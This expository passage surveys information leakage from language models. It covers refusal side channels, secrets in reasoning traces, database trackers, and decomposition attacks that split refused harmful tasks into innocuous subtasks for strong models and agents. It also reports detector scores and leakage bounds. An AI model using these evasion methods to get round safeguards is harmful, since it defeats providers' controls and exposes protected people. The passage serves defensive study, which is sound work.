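Fairoze and colleagues then replaced numbers with the personal details that an assistant stores about its user. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a random selection from 15 such memories and asked it for routine pieces of writing. The trained reader had to determine whether a particular memory was in the context. For comparison, they gave the same task to a language model judge told to look for explicit repetition of the memory.

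One output was an email explaining a change in the user's productivity. It mentioned four days of leave for court appearances, and both the trained reader and the judge detected that memory. Another memory was that the user had read two books about adoption. The email did not discuss the books, and only the trained reader detected that memory.

Fairoze and colleagues measured each reader's success by its advantage, the share of present memories it detected minus the share of absent ones it wrongly reported. The trained reader detected 63.8% of present memories and wrongly reported 31.9% of absent ones, for an advantage of 0.319. The judge detected 8.2% and wrongly reported 2.4%, for an advantage of 0.058. When the researchers made the trained reader as cautious as the judge, it detected 14.0%, or 1.7 times as many as the judge.

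A positive verdict from the trained reader is only modest evidence about any one memory. If a memory is as likely as not to be in the context, a positive verdict at the reader's usual setting raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.67. The experiment also covered only one model and one user profile, and a judge told to look for implied facts as well might have narrowed the gap. Even so, a test that checks only for repetition would miss most of what the trained reader detected.

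The models in both studies date from early 2026 or earlier, before GPT-6 Astra. Later models may behave differently, but there is little reason to assume that greater capability will solve the problem. Besides the effect of size that Holtzman and West found, Fairoze and colleagues found that two of the three later stages of training made an open model's secrets easier to recover.

### What a refusal reveals

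A model can also leak by declining to answer. Suppose the company forbids the assistant to say whether a candidate is under investigation for cheating, and the manager thinks there is a 0.20 probability that Dana is. If the file mentions an investigation, the assistant refuses 90% of the time. If it does not, the assistant usually sees nothing to protect and says that there is no investigation, so it refuses only 10% of the time. The manager asks and gets a refusal:

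*P*(investigation | refusal) = (0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

The refusal has more than tripled the probability, although it contains nothing from the file. A second refusal, to a separate question with the same refusal rates, would raise the probability to 0.95 if the two decisions were independent.

How much the manager learns depends on the ratio between the refusal rates:

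| Refuses if there is an investigation | Refuses if there is none | Probability after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 45% | 0.33 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.20 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.20 |

If the assistant refuses equally often whether or not there is an investigation, a refusal doesn't change the manager's belief. At a 90% refusal rate, the assistant still answers one question in ten, and those answers may reveal the secret. Always refusing the question leaks nothing, but then the assistant refuses even when there is no investigation, which in this example is 80% of the time.

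The wording of a refusal must not depend on the secret either. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that 72% of 144 GPT-4o refusals without explanations were identical. Newer models vary their refusals more and tend to give reasons. Reasons help honest users, but if the assistant cites confidentiality only when there is an investigation, the explanation reveals that the investigation exists.

### Deciding to refuse without looking at the secret

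Database researchers faced this problem two decades ago. They used auditors, programs that deny a query if its answer, combined with earlier answers, would reveal a secret value. *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides by Shmatikov, gives an example from the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim. A database holds three secret numbers. A user asks for their sum and learns that it is 15, then asks for the largest, and the auditor denies the query. If the largest were 7, the auditor could safely have said so, because the user would not know which number it was. The answer would reveal individual values only if the largest were 5, since all three would then have to be 5, so the user can work out every number in the database from the denial.

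A denial can also leak information when combined with a later answer. In another of Nissim's examples, the numbers lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor must prevent the user from narrowing any of them to a small range. It denies a request for the sum of the first two, from which the user can infer that both are very close to 0 or both very close to 100. If the auditor ignores what that denial revealed, it may then disclose that the second and third add up to 50. This rules out the high values, so the first two must be close to 0 and the third close to 50.

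Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005), in *Simulatable auditing*, addressed this problem by proposing auditors whose decisions a user could predict. A simulatable auditor decides from the queries and the answers already given, without looking at the secret values. If it has already disclosed that three numbers sum to 15 and the user asks for the largest, it checks whether the answer would be revealing for any three numbers with that sum. It would be for three fives, so the auditor denies the query even if the real numbers are 3, 5 and 7. The user could have predicted the denial and therefore learns nothing from it. The drawback is that the auditor also denies queries it could have answered safely.

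The same principle suggests that the hiring assistant should decide whether to refuse before it consults Dana's file. An input filter that reads only the request works this way, but an output filter may not. If it blocks "Dana is under investigation" but lets "Dana is not under investigation" through, a manager who sees a blocked answer can infer that Dana is under investigation. To prevent this, the filter would have to block both answers.

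*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* instead calculates what each denial reveals and takes that into account when auditing the next query. To do this for a language model, the operator would need to know the model's refusal rate for each possible value of the secret, such as the 90% and 10% above.

### Refusals and reasoning that state the secret

Some refusals repeat the information they are supposed to protect. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) tested nine model configurations, including ones with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with protected values in the prompt. Of 895 adversarial trials, 52 leaked a value in the final answer, and 27 of those answers were refusals that quoted it. The hiring assistant would leak this way if it said, "I'm not allowed to tell you that Dana scored 50." A test that counted every refusal as a success would have missed these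 27 leaks, more than half of the total, but a search for the value would have found them. Three configurations never leaked and a few accounted for most of the leaks, so the overall rate of 6% is a poor estimate of any particular model's rate.

Reasoning models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, and some services show users this text or a summary of it. Sam, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information*, told models to reveal a piece of information only to users who gave a password. When users didn't give the password, Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never leaked the password or the information in its answers, but the summaries of its reasoning often contained the password. In one case, the secret was a campfire story. The summary included the story's title and the password, but the model declined to tell the story in its answer.

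Telling models to keep secrets out of their reasoning has had limited success. The models in *Leaky Thoughts* (2025) were told to use placeholders for personal data, but they still wrote at least one real detail in their reasoning between 19% and 78% of the time. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) reports that telling models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference for any model. Depending on the model, between 3% and 49% of complete replies revealed protected information only in the reasoning.

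A test that checks only final answers can therefore make a worse leak look like an improvement. In the same experiments, turning on reasoning for Qwen3 8B reduced the share of its answers that leaked from 55% to 42%, but 65% of replies then leaked in either the answer or the reasoning. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) examined 4,000 cases in which a model could reveal a sensitive conclusion. The conclusion leaked only in the reasoning in 11% of cases and only in the answer in 10%, so a filter has to check both if users can see both. An operator can hide the reasoning, but Holtzman and West point out that it could in principle still influence what the model writes in its answer.

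## When permitted answers add up to a restricted one

Even a filter that checks both the answer and the reasoning can miss a secret spread over several replies, as when two averages revealed Dana's exam score. The same subtraction works on a database of salaries. A company might let its staff ask for average salaries but not individual ones. If the ten people in a department earn 50,000 on average and the nine other than Ann average 48,000, then Ann earns 500,000 − 432,000 = 68,000.

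This is an example of composition, in which several answers together reveal more than each does alone. After the first answer, Ann's salary could be anything from 0 to 500,000. The second answer alone reveals nothing about her, since it leaves her out, but only one salary fits both answers. The system therefore has to check each new answer together with the ones it has already given.

Checking answers in pairs is not enough either. Suppose Ann and Ben earn 110,000 together, Ben and Carla earn 92,000, and Ann and Carla earn 118,000. A user who has only two of these totals can't work out any of the salaries. With all three, the user can add the two totals that include Ann and subtract the third to get 136,000, which is twice Ann's salary.

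### Databases that remember what they have answered

Refusing questions about very small groups rarely protects the people in them, and *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) shows why. Its example is a database of 12 university employees that gives no totals for groups of fewer than two people or more than ten. Dodd is the only female professor of computer science, so the database will not give her salary. But a user can ask for the total salary of the five women, which is $90,000, and then for the total of the four women who are not computer science professors, which is $75,000. The difference is Dodd's salary, $15,000. The description of the four women is a tracker, which lets the user work out the answer to a forbidden question from the answers to permitted ones.

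That tracker works only for Dodd, but a general tracker works for anyone the user can describe. In the same database, the split between men and women can serve as one. The user asks for the total salary of the men plus Dodd ($119,000) and of the women plus Dodd ($90,000, since she is already one of them). Together, these totals count Dodd twice and everyone else once, so subtracting the whole payroll of $194,000 leaves her salary, $15,000. Denning and colleagues found that almost all databases have a general tracker and that it is almost always easy to find. Stricter limits on group size would make a database useless for statistics without making it secure.

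The underlying problem was that the systems kept no record of what they had already disclosed. According to *Secure Databases*, a paper from the same year, even sophisticated access controls had "no notion of a history of information already given out". In 1983, Denning and Schlorer's *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* divided many of the available defenses into "memoryless" and "audit-based" controls, much like today's stateless and stateful monitors.

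Keeping a record of earlier questions did not solve the problem alone. One audit-based control refuses any question about a group that shares more than a few people with an earlier group. It would protect Ann, but it would also block most research, because researchers need to ask about overlapping groups, such as all employees and then only the men. Denning and Schlorer dismiss this control as of no practical interest.

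A more selective design, the audit expert of Chin and Ozsoyoglu, works out what the user could calculate. It keeps a table with one column per person, and each row stands for a total that the user knows or could derive. The average for Ann's department adds a row with a 1 in all ten columns. The average without her would add a row with a 1 in nine of them, and subtracting the second row from the first leaves a single 1, in Ann's column, so the system can detect the leak before it answers. Like a simulatable auditor, it decides whether to answer without using the secret values. But it does not detect approximate leaks, such as a set of answers that places Ann's salary between 67,000 and 69,000.

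The US government has a similar rule for documents. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Compilation* (2013), a collection of unclassified items may be classified if together they reveal an association or relationship that meets the standard for classification and that the items do not reveal separately. The Federation of American Scientists quotes nearly the same wording from an earlier presidential order and reports that the US Navy told staff who classify documents to pay more attention to such compilations. Those staff can apply the rule to a finished document before anyone outside sees it, but a language model gives its answers one at a time and cannot take back earlier ones when a user asks for the last piece of restricted information.

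### A user with a second model

The audit expert can calculate what follows from its answers because they are all sums over a fixed list of people. Nobody has a comparable calculation for answers in ordinary language. A user of a language model can also do part of the work somewhere else. Suppose a school tells its assistant not to do students' homework, but lets it explain methods and check formulas. If a student asks for one of each and then has a weaker chatbot at home write the solution, the assistant's records contain only two ordinary study questions.

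*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested this arrangement on harmful tasks. The stronger model did the difficult but harmless parts, and a weaker model with looser restrictions did the easy but harmful parts. The goal in the main experiment was a working program with a deliberate security flaw. The three versions of Claude 3 used as the stronger model nearly always refused when asked for this directly. As a control, the researchers also had each model do all the parts itself, to see whether splitting the task was enough on its own.

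| Weaker model | Alone, whole task | Alone, in parts | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2% | 3% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 17% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 16% | 31% |

Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone, with or without splitting. Its help raised Llama 2 70B's best result by 39 points. It raised Mixtral's by only 6, since Mixtral could already do a quarter of the tasks, and Llama 2 13B's by only 4, apparently because that model was too weak to use the help. In the control, splitting alone did little and made Mistral and Mixtral worse. These are old models, and GPT-4 judged both whether the programs worked and whether they had the flaw. The experiment still showed that a model can contribute to a harmful result without producing forbidden text.

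### Questions that need both models

A test of how much a strong model contributes needs tasks that the strong model refuses and the weak model cannot do. If the strong model answers directly, the user has no reason to split the task, and a defense has nothing to prevent. If the weak model can do the task alone, the strong model adds nothing. Many older tests fail one of these conditions. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused less than 0.1% of the questions in WMDP, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge.

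Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, created Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses to meet both conditions. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions to be harder and more clearly harmful, and then applied three filters to the 4,800 candidates:

- **Answerable:** three strong models that were willing to answer (DeepSeek V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1) had to agree on the answer, which left 4,042 questions.
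- **Refused:** a safety-trained model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or 3.7 Sonnet, had to refuse, which left 1,227.
- **Hard:** the weak models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral 8x22B, had to be wrong in at least four of five runs, which left about 1% of the original candidates.

This left 50 biology questions and 15 on cybersecurity. (An appendix lists 7,500 biology candidates, which would make the selection even stricter.) The answer key comes from agreement among the three models rather than from an expert, so some of the "correct" answers may be wrong.

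The misuse rate is the share of questions that an attack answers correctly. Misuse uplift is the difference between that rate and the weak model's rate when asked directly:

Δ(*T*) = *r*(attack, *T*) − *r*(weak, *T*)

Here *T* is the set of questions. In the decomposition attack, the weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, broke each question into several that looked harmless. The strong model answered those, and the weak model used the answers to choose an option. The table compares results on the biology questions for the best of four jailbreaks and an improved version of this attack, in which the model that wrote the smaller questions was first trained on harmless questions.

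| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1% | 19% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 47% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | 67% | 66% |
| o3 | 31% | 57% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 71% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 89% | 82% |
| o3-mini | 78% | 86% | 81% |

GPT-5's rise from 1% to 51% overstates the uplift, because the 1% reflects refusals and guessing among four options would score about 25%. Qwen2.5-7B, the weak model, scored close to 25% when asked directly and between 28% and 33% when it did every step of the attack without help. GPT-5 therefore added about 20 points to what the weak model could do by the same method. The uplift on cybersecurity was smaller, partly because the strong models refused fewer of those questions to begin with.

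Splitting lowered accuracy on ordinary WMDP questions, which the strong model was willing to answer, so the extra effort of splitting a question does not explain the gain. Not all the parts passed as harmless. GPT-5 answered only 48% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 42%, but those answers were enough to help the weak model.

### How well detectors recognized the parts

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues also tested whether detectors could distinguish parts of the refused questions from parts of ordinary WMDP questions. They report the area under the curve, which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing would give 0.5.

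Llama Guard 3, a small model built to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, scored 0.60 on the parts and 0.71 on jailbreak prompts. After training on examples of the same attacks, its scores rose to 0.76 and 0.89. A defender would not normally have examples from the attacker's own method, and even with them the model recognized the parts less well than the jailbreaks.

The next detector kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, even if they were hundreds of messages old, and judged them together. This raised the trained Llama Guard's score only from 0.76 to 0.79, but a larger model, Llama 3 70B, improved from 0.71 to 0.86. Keeping the most suspicious prompts worked better than keeping the latest ones, because harmless messages can push older evidence out of a fixed window.

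These scores are too low for automatic blocking. At a threshold that caught 90% of the harmful users, only 13% to 19% of the history-based detector's flags were correct. The paper calls the remaining 81% to 87% the false positive rate, but it is the share of flags that were wrong. The test also leaves out benign requests matched to the harmful ones. On those, a detector that reads only the prompt could not score above 0.5, and one that reads the history could do so only if the two users' other messages differ.

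### Agents that receive one step at a time

An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by editing files or sending messages. When a user gives an agent a task in parts, the results can combine in a company's systems instead of in the user's notes. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces DecompBench, a benchmark built to study this. The paper cites a 2025 espionage campaign in which attackers split up their work for an AI agent. DecompBench has 253 harmful tasks in a simulated workplace with databases, chat, code and file storage. Nearly half of the tasks involve financial crime or tampering with audit records.

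The researchers designed the tasks to be divisible. They listed 335 neutral actions that the workplace's software allows, hand-wrote 101 templates that show which steps depend on which others, and filled in the templates with actions from the list. GPT-4o divided each finished task into three to nine subtasks, averaging six. In one condition, the agent received the whole task at once. In the other, it received the subtasks one by one, and the researchers erased the conversation after each, so only the changes in the workplace carried over.

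Before running the agents, they tested each of the 1,522 subtasks in isolation on three guard models, which are classifiers like Llama Guard 3. The guards labeled between 96.5% and 97.3% of the subtasks benign. A human annotator agreed with at least 94% of each guard's labels on a sample of 150, so the guards were mostly right about the subtasks as written. Even these few flags may be useful, because a defender needs only one per task. If a guard flags 3% of subtasks and the flags fall independently, about one task in six would contain a flag. But the test included no harmless tasks, so it does not show how often the guards would flag honest work too.

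The agents refused far less often when they received the tasks in parts. An agent counted as refusing if it declined the whole task or any subtask, and as succeeding if it passed every check on the outcome.

| Agent | Refused, whole | Refused, in parts | Succeeded, whole | Succeeded, in parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96% | 15% | 0% | 43% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 94% | 17% | 0% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 9% | 0% | 64% |
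| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90% | 6% | 0% | 68% |
| GLM-5.3 | 90% | 6% | 3% | 53% |
| GPT-5-mini | 88% | 6% | 0% | 68% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 24% | 2% | 16% | 32% |

The two newest closed models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, refused more of the divided tasks than the others and completed fewer than the older closed models. Most of their failures were not refusals, which suggests that safety training was not the main reason they completed fewer. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute the lower success rates to overthinking. Across all seven agents, mistakes caused 68% to 97% of failures on divided tasks, so more reliable agents could complete more of them even if they refused just as often.

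### Whether the user could have found the parts anyway

People often object that the parts are available from a search engine. If so, refusing them would inconvenience honest users without stopping anyone else. The relevant measure is marginal uplift, which is how much a system adds to what the user could achieve without it. In the school example, the assistant's marginal uplift is zero if the chatbot at home could have done the homework alone.

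The objection fails for private information. The payroll isn't available through a search engine, so everything the user learns about Ann's salary comes from the company's own system. The objection is more serious for general knowledge such as biology, because textbooks and scientific papers may contain every part. A user still has to know which parts to look for and how they fit together, but in the experiments above, the weaker model or a person supplied that plan. The strong model mainly contributed the answers themselves, which a search engine might also have provided.

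Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses answers only part of the objection. It excluded questions that the weak models could answer from memory, but those models had no search engine. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues say that internet searches and unrestricted open models are enough to solve most earlier safety tests. Testing the objection would require a third condition, in which the weak model looks up the parts instead of asking GPT-5. The weak model scored about 30% without help and 51% with GPT-5. If search results alone raised its score to 45%, for example, GPT-5's marginal uplift would be 6 points instead of about 20.

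The choice of weak model matters just as much. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and users can train away its refusals. With a standard version of the decomposition attack, GPT-5 raised the score of one such model, Qwen2.5-72B, from 68% to 78%, but left Qwen3-235B at 73%. The second result is partly an artifact of the test, because a Qwen3 model helped determine which answers counted as correct. Llama 3.1 405B gained 37 points, but its starting score of 34% was low partly because it refused questions, so an attacker who removed its refusals would probably have gained less. With Gemini 2.5 instead of GPT-5, all four open-weight models tested gained between 12 and 47 points. Uplift therefore depends on both models, and it can shrink when a better open-weight model comes out, even if the strong model and its safeguards stay the same.

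The alternative to an agent is usually another agent, since a search engine cannot edit a database. DecompBench's weak-model control, a small Llama model with its refusals removed, refused nothing and completed none of the 253 tasks. But it received only whole tasks, so its failure does not show that a weak model would also fail at the subtasks. Results for the other open-weight agents suggest that some would succeed. Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small model, completed 32% of the divided tasks, and the larger GLM-5.3 completed 53%, more than either Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6-sol. On this benchmark, a user who already had GLM-5.3 would have gained nothing by sending the subtasks to those two closed models instead.

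Success rates also miss some kinds of uplift. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues point out that a provider's service can help even a user who has a copy of the same model, because the provider may run it on hardware a hundred times faster or connect it to tools and data the user lacks. Similarly, a user might take a week to find an answer with a search engine that a model gives in a minute, but a test that scores only the final answer would record no difference.

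## Measuring leakage and the cost of guaranteeing a limit

A test that scores final answers as right or wrong also misses changes in confidence. Suppose the correct answer to a restricted question is option A, and a user gives it a probability of 0.40, more than any other option. After a conversation with a model, they give it 0.95. They have learned a lot, but an accuracy score like the one in Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses would not change, because their best guess was already correct.

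Glukhov and colleagues argued for judging an attack by what an inferential adversary learns, and they also proposed a finer measure of it. A jailbreak that produces a forbidden but useless paragraph is a success for what they call a security adversary, who only wants a forbidden text, but it gives an inferential adversary nothing of value.

### Counting what the adversary learned

Impermissible information leakage measures how far a model's answers raise an adversary's confidence in a restricted answer. If *p*₀ is the probability that the adversary gave to the correct answer before the conversation (the prior) and *p*₁ is the probability afterward (the posterior), then

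leakage = *p*₁ × log(*p*₁ / *p*₀)

Suppose an adversary has no idea which of four options is the correct answer to a question. If its confidence in the correct option rises from 0.25 to 0.70, the ratio is 2.8 and its natural logarithm is 1.03, so the leakage is 0.70 × 1.03 = 0.72 nats, or 1.04 bits using base-2 logarithms. (One bit is about 0.69 nats, the information needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers.) Complete certainty in the correct option would give 1.39 nats, or 2 bits.

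The logarithm alone gives the same value for a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 as for a rise from 0.1 to 0.9, since both are ninefold. Glukhov and colleagues multiply it by the posterior because an adversary with a posterior of 0.009 still knows almost nothing. The two leaks then measure 0.02 and 1.98 nats.

The weighting doesn't always match what a defender would worry about. A rise in probability from 0.01 to 0.50 counts as 1.96 nats, while a rise from 0.50 to certainty counts as only 0.69, although a hiring manager is more likely to act on the second change.

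Unfounded confidence also raises the score. An adversary that learns nothing but becomes certain of one of four options at random will pick the correct one a quarter of the time and score 1.39 nats. It scores zero otherwise, so its average leakage is 0.35 nats. Researchers who use the measure therefore need to check accuracy too. In the 2025 version of their paper, Glukhov and colleagues report how often an adversary went from a wrong answer to the right one, but not how often one went from right to wrong.

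Mutual information, the standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another, covers changes in belief about every possible answer, while impermissible information leakage covers only the restricted ones. If a model's reply leaves the adversary certain of a wrong option, the adversary's beliefs have shifted by 1.39 nats, but the impermissible leakage is zero. Glukhov and colleagues want this result, since a provider has no reason to prevent such a shift. Dana's exam has only two possible results, so a manager who becomes certain that she did not fail knows that she passed. The company therefore has to restrict both answers, which makes the two measures agree.

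### The 2024 experiment

Glukhov and colleagues used a small model (Mistral 7B or Llama 3.1 8B) as the adversary and Llama 3.1 70B as the target. They could read the adversary's confidence directly from the probabilities it gave to the answer options. The questions came from WMDP, the multiple-choice set on hazardous knowledge. They kept only the questions that the guard model Llama Guard 3 flagged as unsafe, 35 in biology and 64 in chemistry, and used the same guard to filter the target's inputs and outputs.

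In the decomposition attack, the adversary typically asked the target six smaller questions, took notes and then answered the original question. The baseline was PAIR, a standard jailbreak in which a model keeps rewriting one prompt until the target answers it. The table gives mean leakage with its standard error, and the average number of flags per attempt.

| Adversary and attack | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry | Flags, biology | Flags, chemistry |
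|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, decomposition | 0.95 ± 0.22 | 0.48 ± 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B, PAIR | 0.43 ± 0.12 | 0.32 ± 0.12 | 1.15 | 2.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, decomposition | 0.59 ± 0.09 | 0.38 ± 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PAIR | 0.28 ± 0.06 | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.58 |

Decomposition leaked more in every row, although the difference for Mistral on chemistry could easily be chance (*p* = 0.32). Decomposition also drew fewer flags. On biology, Mistral's smaller questions triggered the guard about once in 18 messages, compared with once in 5 for the jailbreak. With Llama as the adversary, the guard raised one flag in about 33 attempts, so a provider that bans accounts after repeated flags would have very little evidence to act on.

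The choice of questions favored decomposition. A guard that has already flagged a question is likely to flag a restatement of it too, and a PAIR prompt has to get past the guard while still asking clearly enough to get a usable answer.

The 2025 version used 744 questions, including some on cybersecurity, with four targets, three adversaries and three guard models. The results supported the same conclusion. One target had undergone unlearning, a kind of training meant to remove hazardous knowledge, and its score on WMDP had fallen from 66% to 38% as a result. Decomposition still worked about as well against it. The harmless parts may have survived the unlearning. Some of the measured gain may also have come from something other than the target's knowledge. The experiment can't rule this out because none of its comparisons had the adversary answer its own smaller questions.

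Decomposition often failed when a smaller question left out the context needed to answer it, or when the original question asked for a single fact that nobody could work out from the answers to smaller ones. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to current systems.

### A cap on expected leakage

If leakage is a number, a provider can try to limit it. Glukhov and colleagues define the expected leakage of a conversation by averaging over the answers the model might give:

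*I* = Σₕ *P*(*h*) × Σₐ *p*(*a* | *h*) × log[*p*(*a* | *h*) / *p*(*a*)]

Here *h* is a possible record of the conversation, *P*(*h*) is its probability, and the second sum runs over the restricted answers *a*. An information censorship mechanism is any system that keeps *I* at or below a chosen limit ε, whatever *k* prompts the adversary sends and whichever prior it starts from in a set the provider has specified.

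Nobody can check every possible set of *k* prompts. Users can also open a new conversation for each question, so the mechanism may have to judge each answer without knowing about the others. Glukhov and colleagues therefore prove what follows from a cap of ε on each single answer:

leakage over *k* answers ≤ *k*ε + *D*

*D* is a dependence term. It measures how much the earlier answers reveal about each later one to somebody who already knows the secret.

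The two averages from the hiring example show why the bound needs *D*. The manager learns little about Dana from either average alone. But anyone who knows that she scored 50, and that all five candidates average 70, can calculate that the other four average 75. Once the secret, her score, is fixed, each average determines the other, so *D* is large and the pair can leak far more than twice what either leaks alone.

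*D* is zero if the answers are independent given the secret, or if they follow from it by a fixed rule. The averages meet neither condition, since they also depend on the other four scores. A decomposition attack may combine answers linked in this way, so a defender can't assume that *D* is zero.

Even with a limit on each answer, the total leakage allowed grows with the number of answers. At 0.05 nats per answer, 28 answers allow 1.40 nats, which is enough to fully reveal which of four options is correct.

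### Answering at random

To show that such a mechanism can exist, Glukhov and colleagues adapted randomised response, a technique that protects people who answer sensitive survey questions. The system returns the model's answer with probability *t* and otherwise returns something uninformative, such as a blank. A blank leaks nothing, so the expected leakage is *t* times the leakage of the answer. To stay within the cap for the worst possible answer, the system sets

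*t* = ε / (worst-case leakage)

or *t* = 1 if that is smaller. If the worst answer leaks 0.5 nats and the cap is 0.05, then *t* = 0.1, and the model may answer one time in ten.

The blank is safe only because chance alone decides when it appears. If the system sent blanks more often when Dana had failed, they would leak in the same way as the selective refusals described earlier.

The cap also limits only the average leakage. One manager in ten gets the full answer and the other nine get nothing, so the cap doesn't protect Dana if her manager is the one who gets it. Other measures apply to single outcomes. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, define maximal leakage as the largest factor by which an observation raises the chance of guessing anything about a secret. *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2022) applies the idea to each disclosed outcome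 separately, so a provider could use it to limit what that one answer in ten reveals.

Users can also ask again, and if each attempt gets a fresh draw, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one answer. The bound allows for this if *k* counts every attempt, but the provider must then set a much lower cap per answer. To keep the total at 0.5 nats over 1,000 attempts, assuming no dependence, the cap would be 0.0005 nats and the model would answer one attempt in a thousand.

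### What honest users lose

Suppose an answer is worth *u* to an honest user and a blank is worth nothing. The expected value of asking is then *t* × *u* + (1 − *t*) × 0 = *t* × *u*. At *t* = 0.1, honest users lose 90% of the model's value wherever the mechanism applies. Halving the cap would also halve the remaining value.

The mechanism would refuse nine in ten requests for a recipe if it were applied to every prompt. A provider would presumably restrict it to sensitive topics, where the refusals would affect people whose benign requests resemble harmful ones, such as the analyst who needs an average for a report.

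Randomised response is a crude method, and a better one might cost less. Glukhov and colleagues prove a limit for every mechanism that respects the cap:

honest user's gain ≤ ε + *H* + *R*

*H* is how uncertain someone who knew the answer to the restricted question would still be about the honest user's question. *R* is what the reply reveals about permitted answers to the restricted question. The limit uses whichever restricted question and prior make *H* + *R* smallest.

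If the honest user needs the fact that the provider restricts, *H* is zero and, apart from *R*, they can learn little more than the adversary is allowed to. For somebody who wants a recipe, *H* is large and the limit has no practical effect. The theorem therefore proves that the limit makes a model less useful to honest users when they need information that overlaps with what malicious users need. It doesn't show that every safeguard must make a model less useful.

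*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) models attackers and defenders as players in a game and also reaches a mixed result. An AI without situational awareness cannot fully help a defender without also fully helping an attacker. But in some games, the AI can choose what to reveal so that the defender gets full help and the attacker gets none.

OpenAI's safe-completion training, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, is a practical attempt at choosing what to reveal. The trained model gives everyone a general answer to a dual-use question and leaves out the dangerous detail, whereas randomised response would give a few people the full answer. OpenAI reports that the training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and more helpful. However, it does not cap leakage, and Uppaal and colleagues found that general answers were often still unsafe.

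Current safeguards already block some safe tasks. *CyberDualEval* (2026) scores models on safe and risky cybersecurity tasks. Five models refused every phase that asked for a proof of concept, so they could earn credit on only 430 of the 587 tasks that the benchmark classed as safe. Providers' filters and switches to a fallback model accounted for 99.5% of refusals by closed models. At the same setting, three open-weight models completed the largest shares of both safe tasks (62% to 68%) and risky tasks (59% to 64%).

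*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers policies so complex that no program can always determine whether an output breaks them. To guarantee that it blocks every violation of such a policy, a guard must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. Those permitted outputs might all be worthless, since the result concerns only their number.

### How many answers an attacker needs

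A provider that can't stop every leak might still limit how many questions a user may ask. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, offer a formula for the fewest queries that an attacker needs:

*N* ≥ log₂(1 / error) / *I*

In this formula, *I* is the number of bits that one response leaks, and the error is the chance of failure the attacker will accept. At 1% error and 0.5 bits per response, *N* is at least 6.64 / 0.5 = 13.3, so the attacker needs at least 14 queries. Halving the number of bits leaked per response doubles the lower bound on *N*.

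The formula is unsafe for small secrets. Suppose each response has a 50% chance of revealing whether Dana passed and otherwise reveals nothing. If passing and failing are equally likely, each response leaks 0.5 bits on average. The chance that six responses all reveal nothing is 1 in 64, and in that case the attacker can still guess correctly half the time. The attacker's overall chance of error is then 1 in 128, so it falls below 1% after 6 queries rather than the 14 given by the formula.

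Kaneko and Baldwin also derive a version that takes account of the number of possible values, *K*:

*N* ≥ [(1 − error) × log₂ *K* − 1] / *I*

At the same error and leak rate, the two versions give these minimums:

| Secret | Possible values | Simple formula | Formula with *K* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 2 | 14 | No minimum |
| Four-option question | 4 | 14 | 2 |
| Exam score from 0 to 100 | 101 | 14 | 12 |
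| Four-digit code | 10,000 | 14 | 25 |

The simple formula follows from the longer one only for secrets with about 211 or more equally likely values. With fewer values, a provider that relied on the simple formula could allow too many questions. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) gives a related rule that also depends on the secret's size. It divides the secret's entropy (the attacker's initial uncertainty in bits) by the most that one answer can leak. For the four-digit code, this gives 27 as the number of answers needed to remove nearly all the uncertainty.

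Even the figure of 25 assumes an attacker who wants to be right 99% of the time. One who accepts being right half the time might need only 12. The version with *K* also assumes that responses are independent given the secret, as Kaneko and Baldwin state in the conference version of their paper. The two averages violate that assumption too.

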